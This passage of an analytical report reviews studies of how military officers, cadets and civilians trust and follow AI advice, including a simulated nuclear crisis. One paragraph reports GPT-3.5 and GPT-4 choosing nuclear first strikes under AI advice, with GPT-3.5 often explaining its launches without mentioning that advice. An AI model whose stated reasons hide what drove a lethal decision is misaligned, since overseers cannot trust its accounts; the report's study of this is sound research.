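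Average trust was 0.67 with international oversight and 0.66 with American oversight, a difference well within the margin of error, although Lushenko emphasizes international regulation. Trust depended on whether the system was regulated at all. Officers who endorsed congressional approval for military AI also trusted the technology more, by 0.14. This figure is less certain than the others because it meets only the looser of the usual thresholds for statistical significance and the survey did not randomly assign these opinions.

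### Two features that made no detectable difference

Whether the AI was on the ground, in the air or in space had no detectable effect on officers' trust. Lushenko had expected officers to trust ground-based systems most, on the theory that ground combat is more vivid to decision-makers. One officer wrote that the domain was unimportant.

It is more surprising that adoption by rivals had no effect. In Lushenko's other survey, officers who felt that the United States had to keep up with foreign adopters also tended to trust AI more. In this survey, a computer assigned whether China, Russia, France, Turkey, Israel or Saudi Arabia also had the technology, and average trust stayed about the same. Nearly all the officers identified China and Russia as adversaries, so they understood which adopters were rivals. This counts against the idea that officers trust a system because a rival has it. They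 may still support it for that reason, but this survey did not ask about support.

The average effect may also be zero because opposing effects cancelled out. Some officers felt less confident in a technology that adversaries used, and one worried that China might have developed ways to counter it. If others took Chinese adoption as a sign that the technology worked, their ratings could have offset those of the first group. The survey included six countries, and each appeared in only about 140 ratings, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

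### How consistent the answers were

To check whether officers answered carefully, Lushenko showed them the same scenario before and after the nine tasks. Their answers matched 87 percent of the time. He also screened for completion times under one minute or over ten, limits that average out to just under seven seconds and about a minute for each of the nine scenarios. Lushenko reports that the results hold when he accounts for attention and consistency.

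The 87 percent is high for this kind of survey. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight prominent political science studies in which people choose between two profiles, such as two candidates for office. When people saw the same pair again moments later, they picked the same profile only about 75 percent of the time. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because two random choices between profiles agree half the time, while two random ratings on a five-point scale agree only a fifth of the time if people use all five points equally. The officers may also have remembered their first answer.

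Inconsistent answers distort estimates based on choices more than those based on ratings. Suppose each respondent reports the opposite of their real preference with probability t. Two answers to the same question agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 75 percent agreement means (1 − t)² + t² = 0.75, which gives t ≈ 0.15. Any measured effect is then 1 − 2t of its true size, so a real difference of 10 percentage points looks like one of about 7. Random errors in ratings tend to cancel out in the average, so this problem probably had little effect on Lushenko's estimates. It would have a larger effect on a conjoint experiment that made officers pick between two strike plans. Clayton and colleagues propose a method that can correct the estimates with only a slight change to the survey, such as a repeated question.

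In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities, and nearly 500 completed it. According to the Modern War Institute article, the cadets trusted the technology more than the war college officers did. They were also more willing to work with a less accurate system, meaning one with more false alarms and wrong targets, especially if it contributed a lot to the mission. A planning staff that includes both generations might therefore disagree about the same program even if everyone had read the same test results.

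### Whether the survey measured trust in strategic decisions

In the survey for Lushenko's 2026 article, officers read about a technology that carries out strikes, protects troops, relays communications or collects intelligence in a war that has already begun. They did not read about a president deciding whether to attack or a staff comparing strategies, and none of them saw a recommended option. The questionnaire therefore does not well support the article's title, which places AI in the war room, or its presentation of the results as evidence about trust in AI for "strategic-level" decisions.

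Lushenko's earlier accounts described the work differently. Lushenko's November 2023 Bulletin article mentioned an ongoing study of officers' trust in "AI-enhanced military technologies". Two months later, the Modern War Institute article was about working with machines "on the battlefield". The strategic description appears in a June 2025 conference abstract by Lushenko, and then in the published article. Researchers often find a broader meaning in their data after collecting them, and that isn't improper, but it doesn't change what the officers had in mind when they answered.

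Lushenko's article appeared in a special journal issue on AI and the decision to go to war. The issue's introduction, *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026), distinguishes AI on the battlefield, which might help to select targets, from AI in the war room, which might inform a government's decision to use force at all. Lushenko likewise describes the strategic level as where leaders debate using force abroad. By that standard, the survey's scenario starts too late to cover a strategic decision.

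Lushenko replies that officers' attitudes toward AI are "likely scalable" from tactics through campaign planning to strategy. Senior officers are responsible for fitting tactical operations into plans that serve strategic ends, such as deterring an enemy or ending a war, so they may judge AI by the same considerations at every level. Lushenko invites researchers who doubt this to add scenarios explicitly about strategic deliberations.

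This reply could be partly right. Lushenko's other experiment varied the level of decision, and officers' trust changed with it. They might still care about the same features at every level. For example, an officer could trust an AI that advises on strategy less than a drone, but want human control of both. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning officers to tactical or strategic versions of the survey and comparing the effect of each feature. If full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 in the tactical version and by 0.30 in the strategic one, Lushenko's estimates would be a poor guide to officers' trust in strategic AI, even though autonomy mattered in both.

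Some evidence from the general public supports Lushenko's findings. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI, ranging from non-lethal decision support to fully autonomous lethal force. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased, which resembles the pattern among Lushenko's officers. People drew few distinctions between most of the uses but disliked fully autonomous killing. Those who saw AI in general as beneficial were much more supportive of its military uses.

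But officers may be better than the public at telling these uses apart. Jungherr and colleagues reason that most people know little about military systems and fall back on their general opinion of AI. A colonel who has planned strikes and worked with targeting software knows much more. In at least one other experiment, military respondents' judgments also changed with the setting. On the podcast that Lushenko and colleagues recorded, Lushenko described a survey about drone strikes that was open to every chaplain in the US Army. The chaplains' legal and moral judgments could diverge widely, depending especially on whether the strikes took place in a declared war zone. If location alone can affect judgments of a familiar weapon this much, views of AI on a patrol may not carry over to AI that helps choose a war strategy.

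Some of the features also lose their meaning when the AI gives advice. Precision is easy to understand for a system that identifies targets, because it either finds the right vehicle or doesn't. *From reliability to fit*, an Army War College article, argues that reliability is a reasonably good test of whether to trust AI that classifies objects or summarises information, but a worse one for AI that generates plans. A plan can rest on accurate facts and still be a bad idea. When the planning program at the port ranks a nuclear strike above two conventional ones, the colonel can't tell from any rate of "target misidentification" whether the ranking is right.

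### Why the results do not extend to nuclear options

The survey never mentioned nuclear weapons, and Lushenko lists them among the munitions that researchers have yet to study. Adding up the survey's effects gives only a speculative estimate of trust in a nuclear system. For a strike system under shared control, trust would fall by 0.31 with the highest number of civilian deaths (more than 1,000), and rise by 0.11 with maximum precision and 0.09 with international regulation. The net change would be −0.11, less than half a step. On this arithmetic, precision and regulation would offset almost two-thirds of the trust lost to civilian deaths.

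Adding the effects together assumes that each one stays the same whatever the other features are. This is doubtful, because the officers refused to trade deaths against mission success. It also assumes that officers see a nuclear weapon as just another lethal weapon with a high death toll. Every strike in the survey was conventional, so the results cannot show how many officers see it that way. Estimating each effect more precisely would not help, because it would still be an average over conventional scenarios.

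The finding about autonomy also concerns a different role for AI than generating options. Erskine and Miller distinguish between giving a machine discretion over nuclear use and using its output as one input, or even the main input, to a human decision. A machine-generated option is an input, and the planning program leaves control with people, so the −0.09 for full autonomy does not apply to it. The higher trust in shared control does not clearly apply either, because a person who shares control of a drone can stop it, while a colonel who rejects the program's ranking may still depend on its information.

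Officers also learned from the scenarios how many civilians the technology had killed, how many soldiers it had saved and how much it had helped the mission. The colonel at the port would know none of this before the strike. The program might predict 200 civilian deaths, but the colonel would have to decide whether to believe that number as part of deciding whether to follow the program. Officers who rate a system lower because it has killed 200 people could still endorse a strike that kills thousands if they believe a forecast of far fewer deaths.

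## Whether cadets change their answer on an algorithm's advice

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested whether cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains Army officers, would follow advice. The cadets decided whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile, received a recommendation and then decided again. This task is very different from deciding on a nuclear strike, but it has a correct answer, so the researchers could distinguish cadets who took good advice from those who took bad advice.

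### The aircraft task

The cadets learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They practised on five pictures without a time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. Ten test pictures followed, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer. The first five still showed enough to identify the aircraft. The other five were harder and could lack one of the three features entirely, making it impossible to be sure whether the aircraft was friendly.

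After the cadet answered, a "team member" recommended an answer. A computer randomly chose whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. The cadet was reminded of the first answer and then kept or changed it. In some rounds, the cadet instead learned that the team could not be reached, and the first answer stood.

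The researchers recruited cadets through a compulsory introductory course in international relations, so those invited were a cross-section of the academy. The course director emailed 529 cadets, and 236 (44.6 percent) completed the survey for a bonus of 0.1 percent of the course's points. The cadets who volunteered may have been more diligent than those who didn't. For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used 702 respondents from an earlier survey of the public in nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

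### How often they switched

| Adviser | Cadets who changed their answer | Public who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Extensively tested (AI or human) | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still in testing (AI or human) | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets seldom changed their answers, and it made little difference whether the advice came from a machine. The effect of the advice's source was 0.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about −1.7 to 2.5 points, based on roughly 1,040 rounds with each kind of adviser. The true interval is probably somewhat wider, because each cadet contributed several rounds and one person's answers tend to be similar.

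The adviser's testing mattered more. Cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, a difference of 3.9 points (plus or minus about 2). The public made almost no distinction between tested and untested advisers.

The ratios between cadets and the public in this table are more reliable than the switching rates themselves. The paper's summary statistics give overall switching rates of 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public, about twice the rates in the breakdown by adviser. In both sets of figures, cadets switched at a little over half the public's rate.

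Neither set isolates the effect of the advice, because cadets who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. Some people change their mind simply because someone asks them again, and the study cannot show how many switches happened for that reason.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias and algorithm aversion using only the easier rounds with AI advice, where a cadet could check the recommendation against the picture. They sorted those rounds as follows.

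| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Changed to match the advice** | Correct use | Automation bias |
| **Did not change** | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

Cadets showed automation bias in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 percent), and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent). These percentages understate the danger because they include rounds in which the algorithm was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rate was 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3), after adjusting for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes toward AI. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, although the cadets' estimate is based on only 20 mistakes.

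The figures for algorithm aversion are much less useful. Kahn and colleagues report 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public, and conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, 44 percent of them with AI advice, would produce about 519 rounds with advice, and the analysis includes 516. It must therefore include rounds in which the algorithm gave the same answer as the cadet. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft hostile, learned that the algorithm gave the same answer and kept it would count as averse to algorithms.

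The advice should have been right in about half of the 516 rounds, so the 229 cases of "aversion" would make up almost nine in ten of those rounds. Cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, so in most of these cases they probably already agreed with the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, which is that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

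Other researchers avoid this by counting only disagreements. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from a round in which the first answer and the advice match. It uses two ratios, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also adopts. In plain words they are:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

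Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Only a person who can tell good advice from bad scores close to 1 on both ratios. Someone who always follows the algorithm's advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

The second ratio, relative self-reliance, can be roughly estimated for the West Point study. If cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as on the practice pictures, wrong advice contradicted a right answer in 77 of every 100 rounds where it appeared. Cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3 of those 77, so their relative self-reliance was about 0.89. The public got 52 percent of the practice pictures right, which would make its figure about 0.65. These figures are approximate because the time limit may have changed everyone's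 accuracy, but they suggest that the cadets' advantage was larger than the published percentages imply.

### Whether the cadets were better calibrated

People are calibrated when they rely on a system as much as its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are better calibrated than the public, because the cadets were misled by fewer errors and gave more weight to advisers with more testing. The two groups had almost the same general trust in AI, at 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from 0 to 1. A survey of trust alone would not have shown the difference between them, which supports the case for observing decisions.

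Cadets' response to whether an adviser had been tested is weaker evidence of calibration than it looks. Kahn and colleagues varied the accuracy of the advice separately from the description of the adviser, so extensively tested advisers were wrong about as often as untested ones, and cadets who listened more to the tested ones gained nothing by it. Listening more was still sensible, since testing usually makes a system more reliable, but the experiment measured only how cadets responded to a label. To measure calibration, researchers would have to make the tested adviser more accurate and see whether reliance rose by the right amount.

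The comparison with the public has a bigger problem. With two possible answers, the public's 52 percent in practice is about what coin tosses would produce, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Let s be a person's own accuracy and a the adviser's. If their errors are independent and the two disagree, the probability that the adviser is right is

a(1 − s) / [a(1 − s) + s(1 − a)]

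If people expect an adviser to be right 70 percent of the time, the formula gives 0.41 for a cadet with 77 percent accuracy, so the cadet should keep the first answer. It gives 0.68 for a member of the public with 52 percent accuracy, who should switch. Both would be perfectly calibrated to what they knew, but the member of the public would make more of the mistakes the study counts as automation bias.

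Carelessness could have the same effect. A respondent who clicked at random without reading the advice would start with the right answer half the time and change half of those answers to the wrong one, showing "automation bias" in 25 percent of the rounds with wrong advice. The public's 18.2 percent might therefore include many people who were not paying attention. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but a score out of five measures skill and effort only roughly.

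### AI knowledge and reliance

The task and the comparison group both came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a study of 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. They theorised that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little become overconfident, and those who know a lot recognise its limits.

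Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it in one index. The chance that people changed their answer on an algorithm's advice was 20 percent at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25 percent and fell to 16 percent at the top. The estimate for the top of the index depends on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

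A switch is not necessarily a mistake, so the peak at 25 percent could partly reflect people taking good advice. Horowitz and Kahn have better evidence on whether switching helped respondents who did poorly in practice and so were unsure of their own skill. Among those with little background in AI, only about half of the switches that changed accuracy corrected a wrong answer, and the rest replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among those with more background, nearly 70 percent were corrections.

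People with perfect practice scores changed their answer on AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for people who got every practice picture wrong. A description of extensive testing mainly influenced people who already trusted AI more than average. If officers respond the same way, publishing a planning program's test results would persuade its supporters more than its sceptics.

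Kahn and colleagues suggest that cadets did better because West Point teaches them about AI and about decisions with serious consequences. The cadets did know more about AI, averaging 0.41 on the index compared with 0.25 for the young public group, and 33 of the 236 cadets answered both quiz questions correctly. But in the model of wrong-advice rounds, the index had almost no relationship with automation bias, while being a cadet still made a large difference. This result doesn't directly support the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets, although the model fits a straight line and could miss a rise and fall like the one in the earlier study.

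West Point also selects its students, and the cadets surveyed were earning course credit. They took the survey in 2025, after chatbots had become common, while the public took it in 2022. Any of these differences might have contributed. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training was the cause, and Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026). That headline overstates the study, which did not train anyone. An academy could test whether the training was the cause by giving half a class the AI instruction before the aircraft task and the other half afterwards.

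### From aircraft to the port

In a before-and-after design, the first answer would show whether the colonel at the port already favored the nuclear option before seeing the machine's advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds that researchers who know a person's own prediction can calculate how well that person would do by combining it optimally with the machine's advice. They can then compare actual decisions with that benchmark.

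Asking for a first answer may also have discouraged cadets from changing it. People who have just committed themselves may want to look consistent, and the cadets saw a reminder of their choice as they decided again. A staff officer might see the program's ranking before forming any view, so the West Point figures could understate how often officers would follow a ranking in that situation. Because cadets could revise an answer only after receiving advice, the study also could not capture errors of omission, in which people overlook something because the machine raised no alert. At the port, such an error could mean never considering an option that the program left off its list.

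The cadets were about 22 and had yet to command anyone. Inexperienced participants are a common weakness in the field. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used novices. Experience might make a colonel harder to sway, just as members of the public who were skilled at recognising aircraft were harder to sway. But those people had seen their practice scores, and no serving officer has had feedback on decisions in a nuclear war. A colonel's confidence could come from conventional operations and not indicate good judgment about nuclear ones. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with mid-career and late-career officers.

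The tasks differ even more than the people. In the easier rounds, a cadet could check the advice by looking at the aircraft's tail again. The colonel can check some of a program's work, such as the range of a missile, but not its forecast of how the enemy would respond to a nuclear strike. That forecast is more like the advice in the harder aircraft rounds, which Kahn and colleagues left out of their accuracy analysis because respondents could not verify it. Even in those rounds, the researchers knew the correct answer, which nobody knows for the port.

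One experiment has used the before-and-after method on a wartime decision without a right answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months in a simulated command center with either a humanoid robot or a person as an assistant. The cadets then faced a dilemma about a conventional war. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, which would kill 6 million people, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, which would kill 4 million. They chose, read the assistant's written advice to minimize total deaths, and chose again.

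Almost half of the cadets changed their answer after receiving advice: 20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original answer. With groups this small, the difference between the robot and human shares has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points, so the similar results do not show that the source made no difference. The study also had no group that answered repeatedly without advice. Some cadets may have taken each new recommendation as a hint that the researchers expected a new answer.

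These cadets still deferred to the algorithm far more readily than the ones at West Point. The obvious explanation is that a cadet cannot check how many soldiers a civilian's life is worth the way he can check the shape of a wing. An Australian experiment by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, is consistent with that. They showed 81 trainee officers short films of a person approaching friendly troops and asked them to shoot or hold fire. Some films carried labels like those from image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on the decisions, although the estimates do not rule out a moderate one. The trainees could see the rifle or the camera for themselves, and the researchers had warned them that labels might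 be mistaken.

If this explanation is right, the low rate of automation bias at West Point is little reason to expect a low rate among officers considering nuclear options. Officers would have most reason to rely on a program for the judgments they are least able to check. They might also refuse to rely on it at all, because a nuclear decision could kill many people and the aircraft task didn't include that risk.

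Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes an experiment conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in which participants decided whether to approve strikes. They approved more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the research included two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and used a close replica of a real targeting system.

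The Israeli study calls this algorithm aversion, though reluctance to approve a deadly strike on a machine's advice is an error only if the machine is at least as reliable as the analysts. Either way, the source of the advice affected decisions about strikes but had no detectable effect on judgments about pictures of aircraft. A nuclear option would involve far more deaths than those strikes, which might make officers still more reluctant to accept it from a machine. But the program at the port would also supply forecasts, casualty estimates and reasons for its ranking, the kind of detail that closed the gap in the Israeli study.

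## AI advice in a simulated nuclear crisis

The experiment closest to this report's subject is an undergraduate thesis whose participants were mostly civilians. Tao Burga wrote it at Brown University, according to IAPS, the policy institute that later made him a fellow, and he summarises it in *AI-nuclear integration*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He put participants in a position like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer warning of American missiles to be a false alarm.

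### Five crises with North Korea

Burga's 113 participants worked through five simulated crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 early-warning indicators. One might show nothing abnormal, while another might show that North Korean communications had suddenly gone almost silent, possibly because commanders were switching to secure channels before an attack. Participants had 105 seconds, or about four seconds per indicator, to read the indicators, estimate the probability of a North Korean launch, and decide whether to strike first with nuclear weapons.

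One group worked without help. The other two also saw a risk assessment based on the same 25 indicators, and believed it came from a language model trained on military and nuclear data. But Burga had set the assessments himself to see what people did when the supposed AI advice conflicted with the indicators.

The first four crises served as training. They came in random order, and after each one participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In one AI group, the AI's assessments roughly matched the outcome all four times, while in the other, the AI gave one low-risk crisis an unreasonably high rating. In the fifth crisis, which was the test, the indicators did not look dangerous, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

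| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 of 34 | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable | 11 of 35 | 31.4% |
| AI that had made one bad error | 4 of 44 | 9.1% |

Burga's summary gives percentages without counts, but only one set of whole numbers produces all three percentages and adds up to 113. These counts also reproduce the p-value of 0.967 that Burga reports for the difference between the first and last groups.

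### How much eighteen launches can establish

Reliable AI advice raised the launch rate by 22.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 41 points. Across that range, the advice would persuade between one person in 20 and two in five to start a nuclear war they would otherwise have avoided. Burga describes the result as a more than threefold increase, which is correct for this sample, but the interval for that ratio runs from about 1.1 to 12.

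The finding also depends on very few people. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a probability of about 0.03 that a gap at least this large would arise if the advice made no difference. If one of the eleven had held back, the probability would be 0.06, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

A study this small is likely to exaggerate any effect it detects. If the advice really raised launches by 10 percentage points, a comparison of 35 people with 34 would find a significant increase less than a quarter of the time, and only when chance had inflated the gap well beyond 10 points. The true effect could easily be half the 23 points Burga observed, so a planner who wanted a single estimate from this experiment would do better to assume a lower number.

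The launch rates can also give a rough idea of how many people the AI persuaded. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a method for experiments in which nobody gives a first answer before seeing the advice. It divides the change between the groups by the share of the control group that disagreed with the advice, since only those people had anything to change:

(31.4 − 8.8) / (100 − 8.8) ≈ 0.25

The reliable AI changed the decision of about a quarter of the people who would not otherwise have launched. At West Point, wrong advice led people to abandon roughly one right answer in nine. The two figures come from very different tasks, and the interval around Burga's is wide enough to include the West Point rate. But they give no sign that people stop being swayed by a machine's advice when the subject is nuclear war, at least on a questionnaire.

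### The forecast and the recommendation

In the fifth crisis, the AI gave participants a forecast of 67 percent and a recommendation to strike. Burga's other results suggest that the forecast may account for most of the AI's effect on launch decisions. Participants' own estimates of the danger correctly classified 89.2 percent of their launch decisions, and they tended to launch once their estimate passed about 61 percent. The reliable AI raised both those estimates and the launch rate. Anyone who adopted its 67 percent figure would have been above the 61 percent threshold even without the recommendation.

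This evidence is only suggestive, because a person who had already decided to follow the recommendation might have reported a high estimate to be consistent with that decision. Burga could have tested the forecast's own effect by showing it to another group without the recommendation. In the port case, a commander could forbid the planning program to rank nuclear options but still let it forecast what the enemy will do, as the Heritage Foundation proposal would. That rule would offer little protection if forecasts alone influence people's decisions.

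The result also depends on the AI's estimate falling just above the participants' threshold. If officers wanted to be 90 percent sure of an attack before striking first, the same AI could shift their beliefs just as far without producing any launches. An experiment that recorded only launches would then report no effect, even though the officers' beliefs had changed.

### Whether it was automation bias

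Burga measures automation bias as the difference in launch rates between the group with the reliable AI and the group without AI. This difference is the advice effect, which by itself cannot show that people relied on the AI too much.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe people with automation bias as favouring a system's output even when other information contradicts it. The participants' reliance on the AI in the fifth crisis fits that description, because the indicators contradicted its assessment. Whether that reliance was excessive depends on how much confidence in the AI was justified, and four correct assessments out of four is a good record.

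A careful person could launch in one group and hold back in the other without making a mistake in reasoning. Suppose the indicators alone imply a 25 percent chance of attack, or odds of 1 to 3. A simple rule for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each AI's record, which puts the reliable AI's accuracy at 5/6. If it is equally accurate whether or not an attack is coming, its alarm multiplies the odds by five, to 5 to 3, or 62.5 percent. That is just past the participants' usual threshold, so this person launches. The AI with one error in four has an estimated accuracy of 4/6, so its alarm only doubles the odds, to 2 to 3, or 40 percent, and the person holds back.

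The objection to this defence is that the AI's assessment contained no new information. It drew on the same 25 indicators that participants could see, so the calculation above counts them twice, and someone who had weighed them all properly should have ignored the alarm. But few people can weigh 25 indicators in 105 seconds, and someone who had skimmed half of them had reason to think that the alarm was based on something in the rest. Eleven launches among 35 people could reflect blind deference, sensible reliance under time pressure, or some of each.

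The time limit may also explain why Burga's participants listened to the AI when the trainee officers in the Australian experiment by Dobos and colleagues apparently did not. The trainees could recognise a rifle at a glance, whereas Burga's participants had to combine two dozen separate clues and may not have had time to check the AI's advice against them.

Asking participants for their reasons might not have shown whether the AI's advice influenced them, because people can be wrong about what persuaded them. Burga also gave the survey to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times per condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation cited the indicators and did not mention the AI's advice. Both models are now long out of date.

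### What one earlier error did

Participants who had seen the AI fail once launched about as rarely as those who had no AI. Burga concludes that seeing the failure protected them against automation bias and recommends that nuclear operators train with simulated failures.

The comparison between the two AI groups supports him. The group whose AI made no errors launched 22 percentage points more often than the group that saw an error, with an interval of about 5 to 40 points. But the data are too imprecise to support the claim that one error removed the AI's influence altogether. The difference between the group that saw an error and the group without AI was close to zero, with a margin of about 13 points in either direction. The AI's advice could still have raised the launch rate by 10 percentage points among people who had seen it fail, and a study of this size would probably have missed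 the effect.

Earlier research has also found sharp reactions to a machine's mistakes. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* recounts an influential experiment in which Dietvorst and colleagues paid people for accurate forecasts. Those who had seen an algorithm err became less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even in a task where the humans' errors were nearly twice as large. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes one explanation, which is that people expect machines to be perfect. They take an error as proof that the system is broken, but attribute a person's error to circumstances.

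Other evidence points to a milder response to AI errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool that drew diagrams and got one, three or five out of ten wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. Someone who cared only about the money and expected the tool to do as well as it had in the demonstration would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. By that standard, participants undervalued the most accurate tool and lowered their bids too little as errors increased, although success also depended on how well they wrote their own instructions.

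The kind of error the AI made in training may explain the stronger reaction in Burga's experiment. In training, the AI raised the alarm over a low-risk crisis, and in the test it appeared to do so again. Participants could have learned only that this system raises false alarms, without becoming more critical of AI in general. If so, training on false alarms would do little to help an operator whose system fails in another way, such as by omitting a good conventional option. A fourth group whose AI had missed a real attack during training would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

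There was also no test crisis in which the AI was right and the indicators were misleading, so it is unclear whether participants who had seen an error were judging the advice better or merely ignoring it. Ignoring it would have helped them in the fifth crisis but hurt them in one where the AI was right. Burga's recommendation is still sensible, since a simulated failure does little harm, but a training programme should also include cases where the machine is right and the officer's first impression is wrong.

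Burga's participants could learn from the AI's error because they found out within minutes whether North Korea had launched. A regional staff gets such feedback from exercises and conventional war, but not on forecasts of nuclear retaliation. When the AI makes its first nuclear recommendation, it might have a perfect record, but only on easier questions.

### The missing human adviser

No group received the 67 percent forecast and the recommendation from a person. Burga acknowledges this gap and says a credible human assessment might have swayed participants equally, in which case "automation bias" may be the wrong term for the effect.

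*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved their estimates 32 percent of the way towards the advice when they had reason to think the adviser poor, 37 percent when the adviser was described neutrally and 48 percent when the adviser seemed good. Signs of the adviser's quality were the only factor that independently predicted how much weight the advice received. Burga's two AI groups were given different signs of the adviser's quality, so the difference in their launch rates may have little to do with the adviser being a machine.

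However, that ordinary level of influence may not be enough to explain the launches. A participant who thought the chance of attack was 20 percent and moved 48 percent of the way to the AI's figure of 67 would end up at about 43, well below the threshold of 61. Reaching 61 would require moving 87 percent of the way. The eleven who launched had either been worried already or accepted the AI's figure almost entirely. An average of 48 percent could include some people who accept advice almost entirely and others who ignore it. Testing whether the AI made near-total acceptance more common would require a comparison group with a human adviser.

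Existing studies disagree about whether a human or an algorithmic adviser would have had more influence. Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same kind of advice from other people. This preference weakened when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, which is closer to the choice Burga's participants faced. The Israeli strike experiments, since published as *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found the opposite preference. They also concerned decisions to kill, so they may better indicate the direction of the source effect.

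The Israeli study found no automation bias. That finding and Burga's could both be true, even though they seem to conflict, because the Israeli study measured the source effect and Burga's thesis measured the advice effect. If so, citing the Israeli result as reassurance about nuclear decision aids would be misleading, as would citing the thesis as evidence that people defer to machines in particular.

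Adding a group of 35 people with a human adviser would not have settled whether the source of the advice mattered. If about 31 percent of that group had also launched, the estimated difference between the AI and human groups would have had a margin of error of 22 percentage points. A useful comparison needs far more respondents than Burga could recruit. It would still be worth making, because the remedy depends on the result. If a mistaken 67 percent figure leads to as many launches when it comes from a human analyst, replacing the AI with an analyst would help only if the analyst made fewer mistakes.

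### Larger or smaller effects among officers

Burga's participants were 27 years old on average, and 68 percent reported no significant relevant expertise. Nine percent, or about ten people, had some military affiliation. With only three or four of them in each group, the experiment cannot show whether military people respond differently.

Research on other professions suggests that officers would take less advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews studies in which experts discounted good recommendations while novices followed bad ones. Experienced radiologists, for example, were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, particularly when it contradicted their first diagnosis. In the experiments by Logg and colleagues, professional forecasters gave algorithms less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. An officer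 may be an expert on missiles but a novice on North Korean decision-making, so it is hard to know whether officers would discount good advice or follow bad advice.

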